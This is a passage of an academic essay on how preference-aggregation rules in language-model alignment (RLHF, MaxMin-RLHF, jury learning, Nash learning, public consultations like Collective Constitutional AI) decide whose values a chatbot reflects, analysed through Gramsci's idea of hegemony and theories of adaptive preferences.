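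Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views while limiting the damage to calibration. They give each reward model a disagreement score, the chance that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair of answers. M and N rank our three answers in opposite orders, so M's reward model scores 0.3 and N's scores 0.7. The strictest cut-off their theorem covers is twice the lowest achievable score, or 0.6 here for a perfectly calibrated set. At that cut-off, N's reward model is an outlier and the developer may drop it, although three people in ten share its view. At three times the lowest score, it stays. The theorem doesn't determine which cut-off to use, so the developer's choice decides whether N is represented.

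Pooled comparisons also don't show how many people rank each answer first. Suppose that 40 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 30 per cent rank them B, A, C, and the other 30 per cent rank them C, A, B. As before, 70 per cent prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. But only 40 per cent now rank A first, instead of 70.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that different populations can produce identical comparisons, so no method can always recover the shares needed for proportional sampling. The paper's method works out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and guarantees each group's favourite at least some fraction of that group's share. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting, so no group can guarantee that its favourite wins unless that group is the whole population. A developer who wants exact proportions has to ask people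 for their favourites or record who made each comparison.

### Juries, steering and named groups

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for detecting toxic comments, requires the developer to choose whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, including six women and four Black people. Software repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their labels and reports the typical verdict. When Gordon's team asked online discussion moderators to design juries, the verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier for 14 per cent of comments. In our example, a jury of eight people from M and four from N would prefer A to C, while a jury of five from M and seven from N would prefer C. The method makes the developer's choice of jury visible but doesn't establish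 which jury is right.

A steerable model adapts its answer to an outlook that the user or developer specifies. Developers can train a model to do this, or instruct it to answer, for example, as a trade unionist would. Instructing the model takes little effort but is unreliable, because models often respond with stereotypes. A worker who asks for the union's view may instead get the views attributed to unions in the training text.

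Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, also describe "Overton" models, which present every reasonable answer at once. Such models seem well suited to giving advice, but the paper's formal definition counts an answer as reasonable if most of the population would agree with it. Read literally, that could exclude C, which 70 per cent of people consider worthless, and the user would see only answers that the majority already accepts. They acknowledge that deciding what is reasonable remains difficult, and warn that a badly drawn boundary can create false balance.

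*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the most precise recent guarantee for groups. Its method trains one model whose answers can depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap, so a user can be both a night-shift worker and a union member. For every group at once, the method limits how far the model can fall short of the best fixed mix of answers for that group. The guarantee requires a population sample about thirty times as large for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population as for one that makes up 30 per cent.

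Distortion here means the value of a group's best fixed mix of answers divided by the value the group actually got, so 1 is as good as the best fixed mix. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. But only the groups that the developer names before training starts get their own guarantee, and the method requires knowing which of those groups each user belongs to.

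### What comparisons can guarantee

As in the Pell Grant example, comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, which limits the guarantees. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if each annotator makes one comparison, an indifferent population and one split evenly between two passionate camps both produce a 50–50 result. A developer who wants to avoid dividing people would need to tell these cases apart, and adding more annotators who each make one comparison won't help. Under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish them. The time someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

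Hesitation can also help. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores replaced by that person's values multiplied by a number s. A larger s makes choices follow preferences more closely. With s = 1, M's members pick A over B only 55 per cent of the time, because they like both, while N's members pick B 69 per cent of the time. Overall, B wins 52 per cent of the choices, although 70 per cent of people slightly prefer A. With s = 10, people almost always pick the answer they value more unless the values are close, and A wins 62 per cent of the choices.

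Decisive annotators therefore give the developer less information about strength of feeling. For a single policy that serves everyone, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang worked out the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee if each person makes one comparison:

(s / 2) × (exp(s) + 1) / (exp(s) − 1)

This is about 1.08 when s = 1, 2.5 when s = 5 and 5 when s = 10. When s = 10, the best possible policy might be worth five times as much to people, on average, as the one the method picks. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a model whose answers no rival model's answers would beat on average. It can still miss the best answer, and with fully decisive annotators it would choose A in our example, as a majority vote would.

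Real reward models can do worse than these limits suggest. When a reward model must score answers using a restricted set of features, it can rank one answer below another even if every annotator prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues also report in their survey that many prominent projects reduce each set of votes to a majority verdict before training. This discards the disagreement that most pluralistic methods need.

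A rule that protects a minority may also reward people for lying. Under the highest-average rule, M's members could all claim that B is worth nothing to them. B's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.24, A would win, and N would get nothing. Proportional sampling removes this incentive because a person's report matters only when the software draws that person, and lying would then get them a worse answer.

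Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use menus to describe all rules under which nobody can gain by reporting falsely. Other people's reports determine which model behaviours are on a participant's menu, the participant cannot add to it, and the rule picks the participant's favourite from it. They also show how to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

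They applied these rules to the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random, whether the rule was ordinary RLHF, the highest average or a form of proportional sampling. A welfare floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people made everybody else worse off.

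### When the minority reports the majority's values

Now suppose N's members report M's values as their own. They might fear the client, or have come to think that a sensible person talks to the manager first. Everyone's reported values are then 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. The five rules, which disagreed before, now all choose A. It wins every vote, has the highest average and gives the worst-off group a value of 1. Proportional sampling produces A every time, and a steerable model gives A to both groups.

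The comparison with hegemony fails where annotators record their dissent. When N reported its own values, two of the rules chose B although neither group had accepted the other's outlook, and the choice didn't require M's members to respect N or N's members to trust M. A leading group in Gramsci's sense has to win people over, but a floor or a worst-case rule works even if nobody has been persuaded. We therefore can't treat the behaviour of a model trained this way as evidence of what its annotators have in common.

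The comparison still holds where people never formed or never expressed their dissent. No aggregation rule can recover N's values from reports that contain only M's. If N's members are hiding what they think, anonymity or a private coin toss may reveal it. If they have never considered going to a union, they have no hidden view for a better survey to find. One could object that if they sincerely hold M's values, A is worth 1 to them and they have lost nothing. That may be right, and anyone who denies it needs independent evidence of what N's members would want under other conditions.

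Partial silence affects some rules more than others. If half of N's members report M's values, the recorded split is 85 to 15. The average for A rises to 0.85, above B's 0.8, so the highest-average rule switches to A. It does so whenever fewer than 20 per cent of people report N's values. Proportional sampling still produces C 15 per cent of the time. The worst-case rule still chooses B as long as the developer recognises the remaining dissenters as a group.

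Gramsci made a similar argument about elections. In a note on number and quality in representative government (page 192 of the 1971 edition), he replied to a Fascist writer who had complained in 1932 that democracy decides everything by numbers and gives an idiot's opinion the same weight as a devoted public servant's. Gramsci answered that a group or an individual develops opinions and spreads them, so people don't form them independently. Some groups have far more means of doing this than others. He called counting the votes "the final ceremony of a long process" and thought the count measures how persuasive a few people have been.

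Gramsci did not dismiss elections. He thought the critics of democracy wanted to take from ordinary people even the tiny share of power that a vote gives them, and found it odd that these critics did not complain about the influence of wealth on the result. He would probably have seen a point in counting annotators' preferences equally, but he would have asked who had influenced those preferences.

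Gramsci's note describes ordinary preference training well, since a view that 70 per cent of annotators have been persuaded of usually wins, and training may magnify its lead. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't fit the note well because it deliberately separates a group's influence from its size. A 5 per cent minority that has persuaded nobody else can get as much protection as the other 95 per cent. But its members must first have an outlook of their own and report it, and both depend on the long process he had in mind.

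### Whether every compromise is a concession

A Gramscian might reply that the theory predicts B. Leading groups make concessions, and mentioning the union after a month's delay is a concession that still keeps most workers talking to their managers. If the chatbot recommended C, the Gramscian could call it a passive revolution, Gramsci's term for change directed from above that absorbs some of the opponents' demands and leaves the dominant group in place. A would be hegemony in its plainest form. The theory would then fit all three answers, so it could not explain why the chatbot gave one rather than another. Karl Popper made this complaint about Marxists, who he said found their theory confirmed on every page of the newspaper.

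The complaint is fair if "concession" means any result other than the dominant group's favorite. Gramsci meant only what a group gives up in order to lead others, while keeping its decisive role in the economy. In our example, B wins under the highest-average rule because the average includes N's values. M's members did not offer anything and may not know the rule exists. If there was a concession, whoever chose the rule made it. A company's records could show whether it adopted the rule to quiet critics, to sell to more customers, or because an engineer had read about voting theory.

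None of the three answers threatens anyone's ownership of the firm, since the owners keep it even if a union wins back the overtime. We therefore cannot use the example to test whether a dominant group protects what matters most to it. That test would need questions such as whether employees should take over a factory that the owner plans to close, or whether annotators should be able to veto the release of a model.

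A Gramscian could make the theory testable by predicting that compromise becomes rarer as the dominant group has more to lose from it. Suppose researchers collect 200 questions on which M and N disagree, 100 where owners lose little either way and 100 where they could lose a lot. They check that the two groups disagree equally strongly in both sets, and apply the same rule to both. If the finished chatbot compromises on 60 of the low-stakes questions and 10 of the high-stakes ones, somebody is probably protecting the owners' interests, perhaps by changing the answers after aggregation. If it compromises on 60 and 58, the rule alone accounts for the result, and calling the compromises concessions explains nothing more.

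The theory also implies that N's members should become more willing to accept the leading group's general direction, because concessions are supposed to win their consent. If they keep valuing C at 1 in anonymous ratings, year after year, and use B only because it is the best they can get, the two groups have reached a truce, which can last a long time without either group leading the other.

Three findings together would therefore count against hegemony in a particular system: N keeps its own values when nobody can identify its members, the system compromises as readily on questions where the dominant group has much to lose as on those where it has little, and people outside that group had a real say in the rule. Gramsci's note on elections allows for this result. He wrote that powerful men who cannot win the majority's consent must be either inept or unrepresentative of the national interest,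 so he thought a group could have enormous material power and still fail to lead. Anyone who explains away every such failure as a subtler kind of success claims more than Gramsci did.

### Who sets the questions, the options, the groups and the rule

The same values produced A, B or a mixture of A and C, depending on the rule. Choosing the rule was therefore the most important decision in the example, and neither M nor N made it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and floors in their method "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They add that ordinary RLHF gives the same power to whoever recruits the annotators, because recruitment determines how much each view will count. Their method at least makes the decision visible, so others can dispute it. Public consultations can let outsiders make part of the decision, as when Anthropic asked a sample of Americans to propose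 principles for a chatbot.

Protection for N also depended on somebody having written B. Without B, the highest-average rule would choose A. The worst-case rule would have only A and C, each worth nothing to one of the groups, and could at best alternate between them, giving each group 0.5 on average instead of 0.8. A language model usually writes the options, and it may never suggest a compromise that is uncommon in its training text.

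Even adding a reworded copy of an option can change the result. In the earlier voting example, the union won with an average of 74.5 per cent, against 51 for the quiet word. If we add a clumsier paraphrase of the quiet word, which everyone ranks just below the original, the quiet word's average rises to 67.3 per cent because it beats the paraphrase every time. The union's average falls to 66, so the quiet word wins although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many near-copies of their most common answers, so this could easily happen by accident. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which requires someone to define resemblance.

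The choice of which groups to name matters just as much. A developer will probably think of groups that already appear in surveys, such as women, conservatives or Nigerians, before thinking of people who work unpaid overtime. Gramsci noticed a related problem in the historical record, writing that the most marginal subordinate groups leave few documents behind because it never occurs to them that their history might matter. MaxMin-RLHF avoids naming groups by sorting annotators according to their choices, but this method can only find groups whose members already choose differently from everyone else.

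The questions are chosen before any answers are aggregated. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes between a system that produces varied answers and one in which the people affected have authority over its categories, evidence and rules. One of his cases is a two-year project with 30 community organisations on AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts of what makes a place inclusive, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. They then compared images 37,710 times, and majority voting turned their judgments into training data. People preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but they also frequently chose neither. A neutral choice might mean that the two images were equally good, that one seemed safer and the other more comfortable,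 or that a picture cannot show whether a street is safe. These differences are lost if such judgments are forced into a preference for one image.

Participants in this project had far more influence than paid annotators normally have, because they helped define the criteria. Mushkani would go further and let the people affected challenge the categories and have them revised after the system is in use. Gramsci's note contains a similar idea, contrasting parliamentary elections with another representative system, by which his editors think he meant soviets, or workers' councils. In that system, consent "does not end at the moment of voting", because people vote on specific programmes of work and commit themselves to helping carry them out. Annotators' involvement usually ends when they submit their judgments, and they seldom learn which rule combined those judgments with other people's, or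 what the model now outputs when someone asks about unpaid overtime.

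## Whether preferences formed under a dominant outlook can justify the result

A developer whose chatbot nearly always recommends speaking privately to the manager can defend it by pointing out that most annotators preferred that answer, including most of those who work for a wage. A critic who has read Gramsci may object that this preference is a poor defence if the annotators learned to favour the answer that suits employers because employers have prestige.

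1. Combined preferences justify a model's behaviour only if they are people's own.
2. Preferences are not fully people's own if they come from the same power that someone is using them to justify.
3. Some preference data consists of preferences like these.
4. So preference data does not by itself justify the behaviour.

The critic's second step resembles a principle that the British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed in an essay published posthumously in 2005: people's acceptance does not count in their rulers' favour if the rulers' own coercive power produced it. But nobody coerced Carla, who gives her firm an unpaid hour because she thinks a decent employee would. The step therefore claims more than Williams did and needs separate support.

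### When a preference is someone's own

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want whatever is available. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm. Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies wants of this kind.

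He also suggested how to recognise them. Suppose Carla prefers the quiet word while her firm has no union, prefers the union once there is one, and goes back to the quiet word when the union closes. Her preference follows what is available. If she had learned something from dealing with the union, she would not have gone back.

The fox is a difficult case for a Gramscian, however, because nobody persuaded him to stop wanting the grapes. Elster criticised Lukes for moving too quickly from the fact that resignation benefits the powerful to the conclusion that they caused it. Carla may have given up on unions because there was none to join, not because a manager persuaded her. Her preference would then be adaptive but not hegemonic.

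The economist Amartya Sen drew on a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "indifferent", while no widows did, although widows were a badly deprived group. Between 2 and 3 per cent of each group said they were ill. People who expect little may report little wrong, and chatbot ratings could have the same weakness. A worker who has never been paid for overtime may give a high score to any answer that takes the subject seriously.

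In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men moved on to better-paid skilled work, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum responds with a list of things every society should make available to its members, whether or not they ask for them, such as bodily health and some control over their surroundings. The list allows a critic to object to how the kiln treated women without proving where Jayamma's attitude came from, but someone has to decide what belongs on it.

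Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that people like Jayamma cannot think for themselves. Many are choosing the best of the bad options they have. Anna, who stays late for fear of dismissal, may prefer the quiet word because her firm gets rid of union members, and that preference is wholly her own. Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences differently, as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that were bad for it, and that the person would probably give up in better conditions.

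Her account suggests a better second step for the critic. A preference formed under bad conditions shows what a person would choose under them, but it can't show that the conditions are acceptable. This version covers Anna, whom the original leaves out, without requiring anyone to decide how much of her preference is really hers.

### What a rating is evidence of

The first step has a different weakness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only a clue to what someone cares about. Two annotators may give the quiet word the same rating, one because she values keeping her job and the other because he thinks subordinates should defer. Proper legal protection for union members might change her choice but would not change his.

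Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than say what they want for themselves. Similarly, a driving examiner's marks need not reflect how she likes to drive. A developer could therefore reject the first step and say that it hired annotators as competent judges of advice, so it doesn't matter whose preferences the data reflects.

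This is a good reply, but the developer now has to show that the annotators are right, and a dominant outlook could make them wrong in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a group in which most annotators fail to notice certain kinds of demeaning language. Counting all their judgments equally would produce a model that harms the people this language targets, even if the majority was sincere.

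Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and none could reasonably reject. Some might get a veto, so that copyright holders, for instance, could block a model from copying their stories even if most users would enjoy the copies. But people bring their existing outlooks to a negotiation too. If employees already think that a reasonable person trusts the manager, they will agree to a standard that favours managers. When actual negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to use the norms people *would* agree to, which gives a good deal of power to whoever works out what those norms are.

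When people's preferences change because they have learned something, a developer can try to satisfy the better-informed ones. But preferences that have adapted to an oppressive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and offer no formula for choosing between the old preferences and the new.

### Social causes, origins and paternalism

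Every preference has social causes. An annotator who favours the union, for example, may have learned to do so from a father who was a shop steward. If social causes disqualified a preference, they would disqualify all preferences.

The critic can answer that the problem is circularity. Every job reference has some cause, but one written by the applicant is worthless. Similarly, a union can't defend its power over its members by citing loyalty it taught them. This answer works, but only when the power being justified shaped the preference. If employers taught annotators to trust employers, this circularity undermines the annotators' support for employers' authority. An AI company's claim that it may decide how its chatbot behaves isn't undermined in this way, since the company didn't raise the annotators. That could change as more people learn from chatbots what good advice sounds like and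 then rate chatbots.

It is also a mistake to treat a belief as false because of where it came from. A worker may have heard from her boss that smoking near the solvent store is dangerous, and it is. The critic should concede this, but can still conclude that preference data alone does not justify the behaviour. If the quiet word turned out to get most employees their money, that result would be a good reason for a chatbot to recommend it, and the annotators' votes would add little.

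The charge of paternalism is more serious, because the people whose preferences look most adapted are usually those with the least power. Suppose a pool has 50 managers and 50 workers, and 45 of the managers and 25 of the workers prefer the quiet word, so that its overall support is 70 per cent. A developer who tried to correct for domination by discarding the workers' ratings as products of a borrowed outlook would remove the less powerful group's views and raise support for the quiet word to 90 per cent.

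The four steps don't require this. One can doubt that a preference justifies a policy without acting against that preference. Sen's survey, for example, gives no reason to deny the widows a say in their medical care. A developer could tell annotators what protection the law gives to union members and ask them again. Without overriding anyone, the chatbot could recommend the quiet word first and also explain how to contact a union.

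The third step is only that some of the data is suspect, so the amount matters. In a pool of 100 people that splits 70 to 30, the majority would be reversed only if more than 20 of the 70 would have chosen the other answer under better conditions. A smaller number can still matter because training magnifies majorities. If 15 would have changed sides, the split becomes 55 to 45. With the earlier assumptions of an even start and β = 0.1, users would then see the union answer in about one conversation in eight instead of one in 4,800. Nobody has measured how many annotators in any commercial dataset would choose differently under better conditions, so critics can't say that such preferences have decided a model's behaviour, and developers can't rule it out.

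### Criticism that starts from good sense

Gramsci did not want to override what people said either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought intellectuals should work on the common sense people already had, "renovating and making 'critical' an already existing activity". With Carla, this would mean starting from her habit of covering for her colleague. Someone could ask her why she does it and whether her reasons apply to her own evenings. She might join a union, or she might keep her view of the unpaid hour and have better grounds for it.

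It is less clear who is entitled to ask whether preferences formed under a dominant outlook can justify the result. Gramsci's answer was a revolutionary party, with a mass membership of ordinary people, a disciplined leadership, and a middle layer to keep the two in contact. Members could discuss a decision before the party made it, but had to obey it afterwards. He expected most people to experience the party's philosophy as a faith. He also wrote that the real test of an outlook's rationality is whether masses of people adopt it.

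These views are hard to combine. A party that has organised people's acceptance of its philosophy could cite that acceptance as proof that the philosophy is sound. The critic found the same circular reasoning in preference data, so Gramsci's remedy fails the critic's own test. Gramsci's articles on the Turin factory occupations are more promising, since they describe workers managing production themselves instead of receiving a doctrine. But even in these articles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he assumed that the workers would largely agree on moral questions.

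For AI models, all the candidates have drawbacks. Developers have a commercial interest in the outcome, and academic critics are self-appointed. Annotators' own organisations come closest to Gramsci's idea of intellectuals who emerge from the group they speak for, but annotators are a tiny share of the people a chatbot advises. None of these candidates can claim to know what other people would think after reflection, so it seems safer to let any of them raise questions, provided the people questioned can reply and keep their view.

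### Asking the public

Some AI companies have tried to solve the problem of authority by asking the public. The best-documented attempt is by Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They began with 21 statements from the researchers, contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275.

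They then sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement with 95 per cent agreement in one group and 70 per cent in the other scored 0.665, below the cut-off of about 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85 per cent in each. The final document contained 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution. It placed more emphasis than that constitution on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

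Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. Both models' answers were still closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservative Americans.

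*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) points out that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, it said this principle encouraged respect for disability rights.

The scoring rule protects the smaller group from the larger one, as intended. But it also favours views that hardly anyone disputes, and Gramsci thought a dominant outlook would be found among them. Anthropic's 2023 account of the project shows that two opposed statements failed for lack of agreement, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. That disagreement resembles the one between the quiet word and the union.

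OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time and differed mostly on political, sexual and graphic content and on criticism of conspiracy theories.

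This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that did the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model read the Spec. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants never saw the final proposals. According to a summary by the website LLMBase, they had favoured letting the chatbot write politically tailored content and erotica for adults, but OpenAI rejected the first and postponed the second.

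In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* the Habermas Machine, a system designed to help people agree. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiment, mostly in groups of about five. Each wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The members criticised the winning draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms. But the experiment was about how to reach agreement, and no developer had committed to changing a model in response.

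In 2026 the consultations became much larger. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that an AI interviewer built by Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided it and what frightened them. Claude sorted the answers and picked out representative quotes. A separate survey of 52,000 Americans found broad agreement across party lines, including a wish for AI companies to be held accountable, but neither survey was a vote on rules for Claude.

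*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions Anthropic also held with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped the discussions "might inform" Claude's constitution and training. One participant told *Scientific American* that everybody at his meeting was keen to listen, but that there was a question of what to do with the information.

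### Consultation or passive revolution

None of these exercises transferred authority from a developer to the public. British Columbia offers an example of how a government can make such a transfer. In 2004 it gave 160 citizens, chosen largely by lot, the task of recommending a voting system. The government promised beforehand to put their choice to a referendum, so it could not quietly drop the proposal after reading it. The citizens recommended a system that neither main party had asked for. The proposal failed in 2005 with 57.7 per cent of the vote, short of the 60 per cent the government had required.

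Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present *Claude's Constitution* as a description of Anthropic's intentions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that such a thorough text appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. OpenAI said in March 2026 that public feedback like that it had collected would help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, a strong claim given that the process ends with an internal review.

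A Gramscian might call this passive revolution. Gramsci's main example was the unification of Italy, in which moderate leaders adopted much of the radicals' programme and won over many of the radicals themselves. When Sicilian peasants at Bronte rose in August 1860, expecting land from Garibaldi, his general Nino Bixio had five men shot. Italy became a national state, but the landowners kept their estates. In AI, critics demanded public control over models, and companies responded by asking the public for input.

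The label fits the companies' dealings with their critics better than their dealings with participants, who were strangers recruited for a study and had made no demands. There is some evidence for the label in OpenAI's statement that it would be less likely to adopt public proposals the higher they came in its hierarchy of rules. This resembles Gramsci's claim that concessions stop short of what is essential. But by "essential" Gramsci meant a group's economic position, and OpenAI's highest rules deal largely with safety. Its decisions on erotica and tailored political content also do not look like attempts to protect profits. Erotica for adults would probably have made OpenAI money, and it refused the political content partly because of the risk of mass manipulation.

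Developers also have decent reasons not to be bound by a poll. Teams that OpenAI funded to experiment with public input found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. A thousand people judging isolated examples may not have considered what happens when millions use the same rule. A developer that meant what it said about public control could still promise in advance to adopt any proposal that passed a set threshold after proper discussion, unless an independent panel agreed to block it. If a developer refused even this limited promise year after year, that would be better evidence of passive revolution than anything in the existing consultations.

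### Lasting contest and communities that build their own

Chantal Mouffe would object to the consultations for another reason. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every political consensus excludes somebody and is the temporary result of one group's hegemony. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight for their position and don't expect the fight to end. On this view, the Habermas Machine and Anthropic's scoring rule both favor agreement when a democracy should keep disagreement alive.

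Mouffe also has a better answer than most to the objection that all preferences have social causes. If every order is hegemonic, nobody can find preferences that power has not shaped, so we should ask instead whether the losers can reopen the question. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He treats alignment as a matter of governance and judges it partly by whether affected communities can contest and reshape decisions. For the overtime question, this might mean publishing the rule behind the chatbot's advice, recording the case against it and letting a union force a review.

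Mouffe's approach has limits. A person asking about unpaid hours wants advice, and a chatbot that lays out the conflict between labour and capital may not help. Mouffe also requires adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, so somebody must decide who doesn't share it. Developers could easily use that exception to exclude people they dislike.

Some communities have built their own systems instead of arguing with developers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a ten-day competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people read more than 200,000 phrases aloud. It used the resulting recordings, over 300 hours of labelled speech, to build software that transcribes the Māori language. It turned down an offer from Lionbridge, an American data company, to buy recordings, and shares its data under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit. The people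 who supplied the data were helping an institution that answers to their own communities and can refuse outside offers.

Te Hiku's project exercises real authority, but only over a narrow task. It transcribes speech, and fluent speakers can usually agree on what somebody said. A community that trained a chatbot to give advice would have to settle its own disputes about work, religion and the sexes, and its elders or better-off members might lead the rest. Te Hiku also can't keep others out of Māori speech recognition. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, had learned from more than a thousand hours of Māori audio, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the people the audio belonged to.

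Gramsci might have been torn about Te Hiku. In 1927 he wrote from prison to his sister Teresina, urging her to let her children speak Sardinian, which he called a language in its own right. But in the notebooks he wrote that people who speak only a dialect have a narrow, provincial view of the world, and he wanted Italians to share a national language and culture. He objected to Italy's leading outlook because of whom it served, but he didn't object to one outlook leading. He hoped the workers' party would replace the old hegemony with a "total and integral" view of the world. A chatbot that moved most of its users from favoring the quiet word to favoring the union might have seemed to him a success. Anyone who thinks the chatbot should leave both answers open needs a reason from outside Gramsci's work, such as Mouffe's claim that the losing side must always be able to try again.
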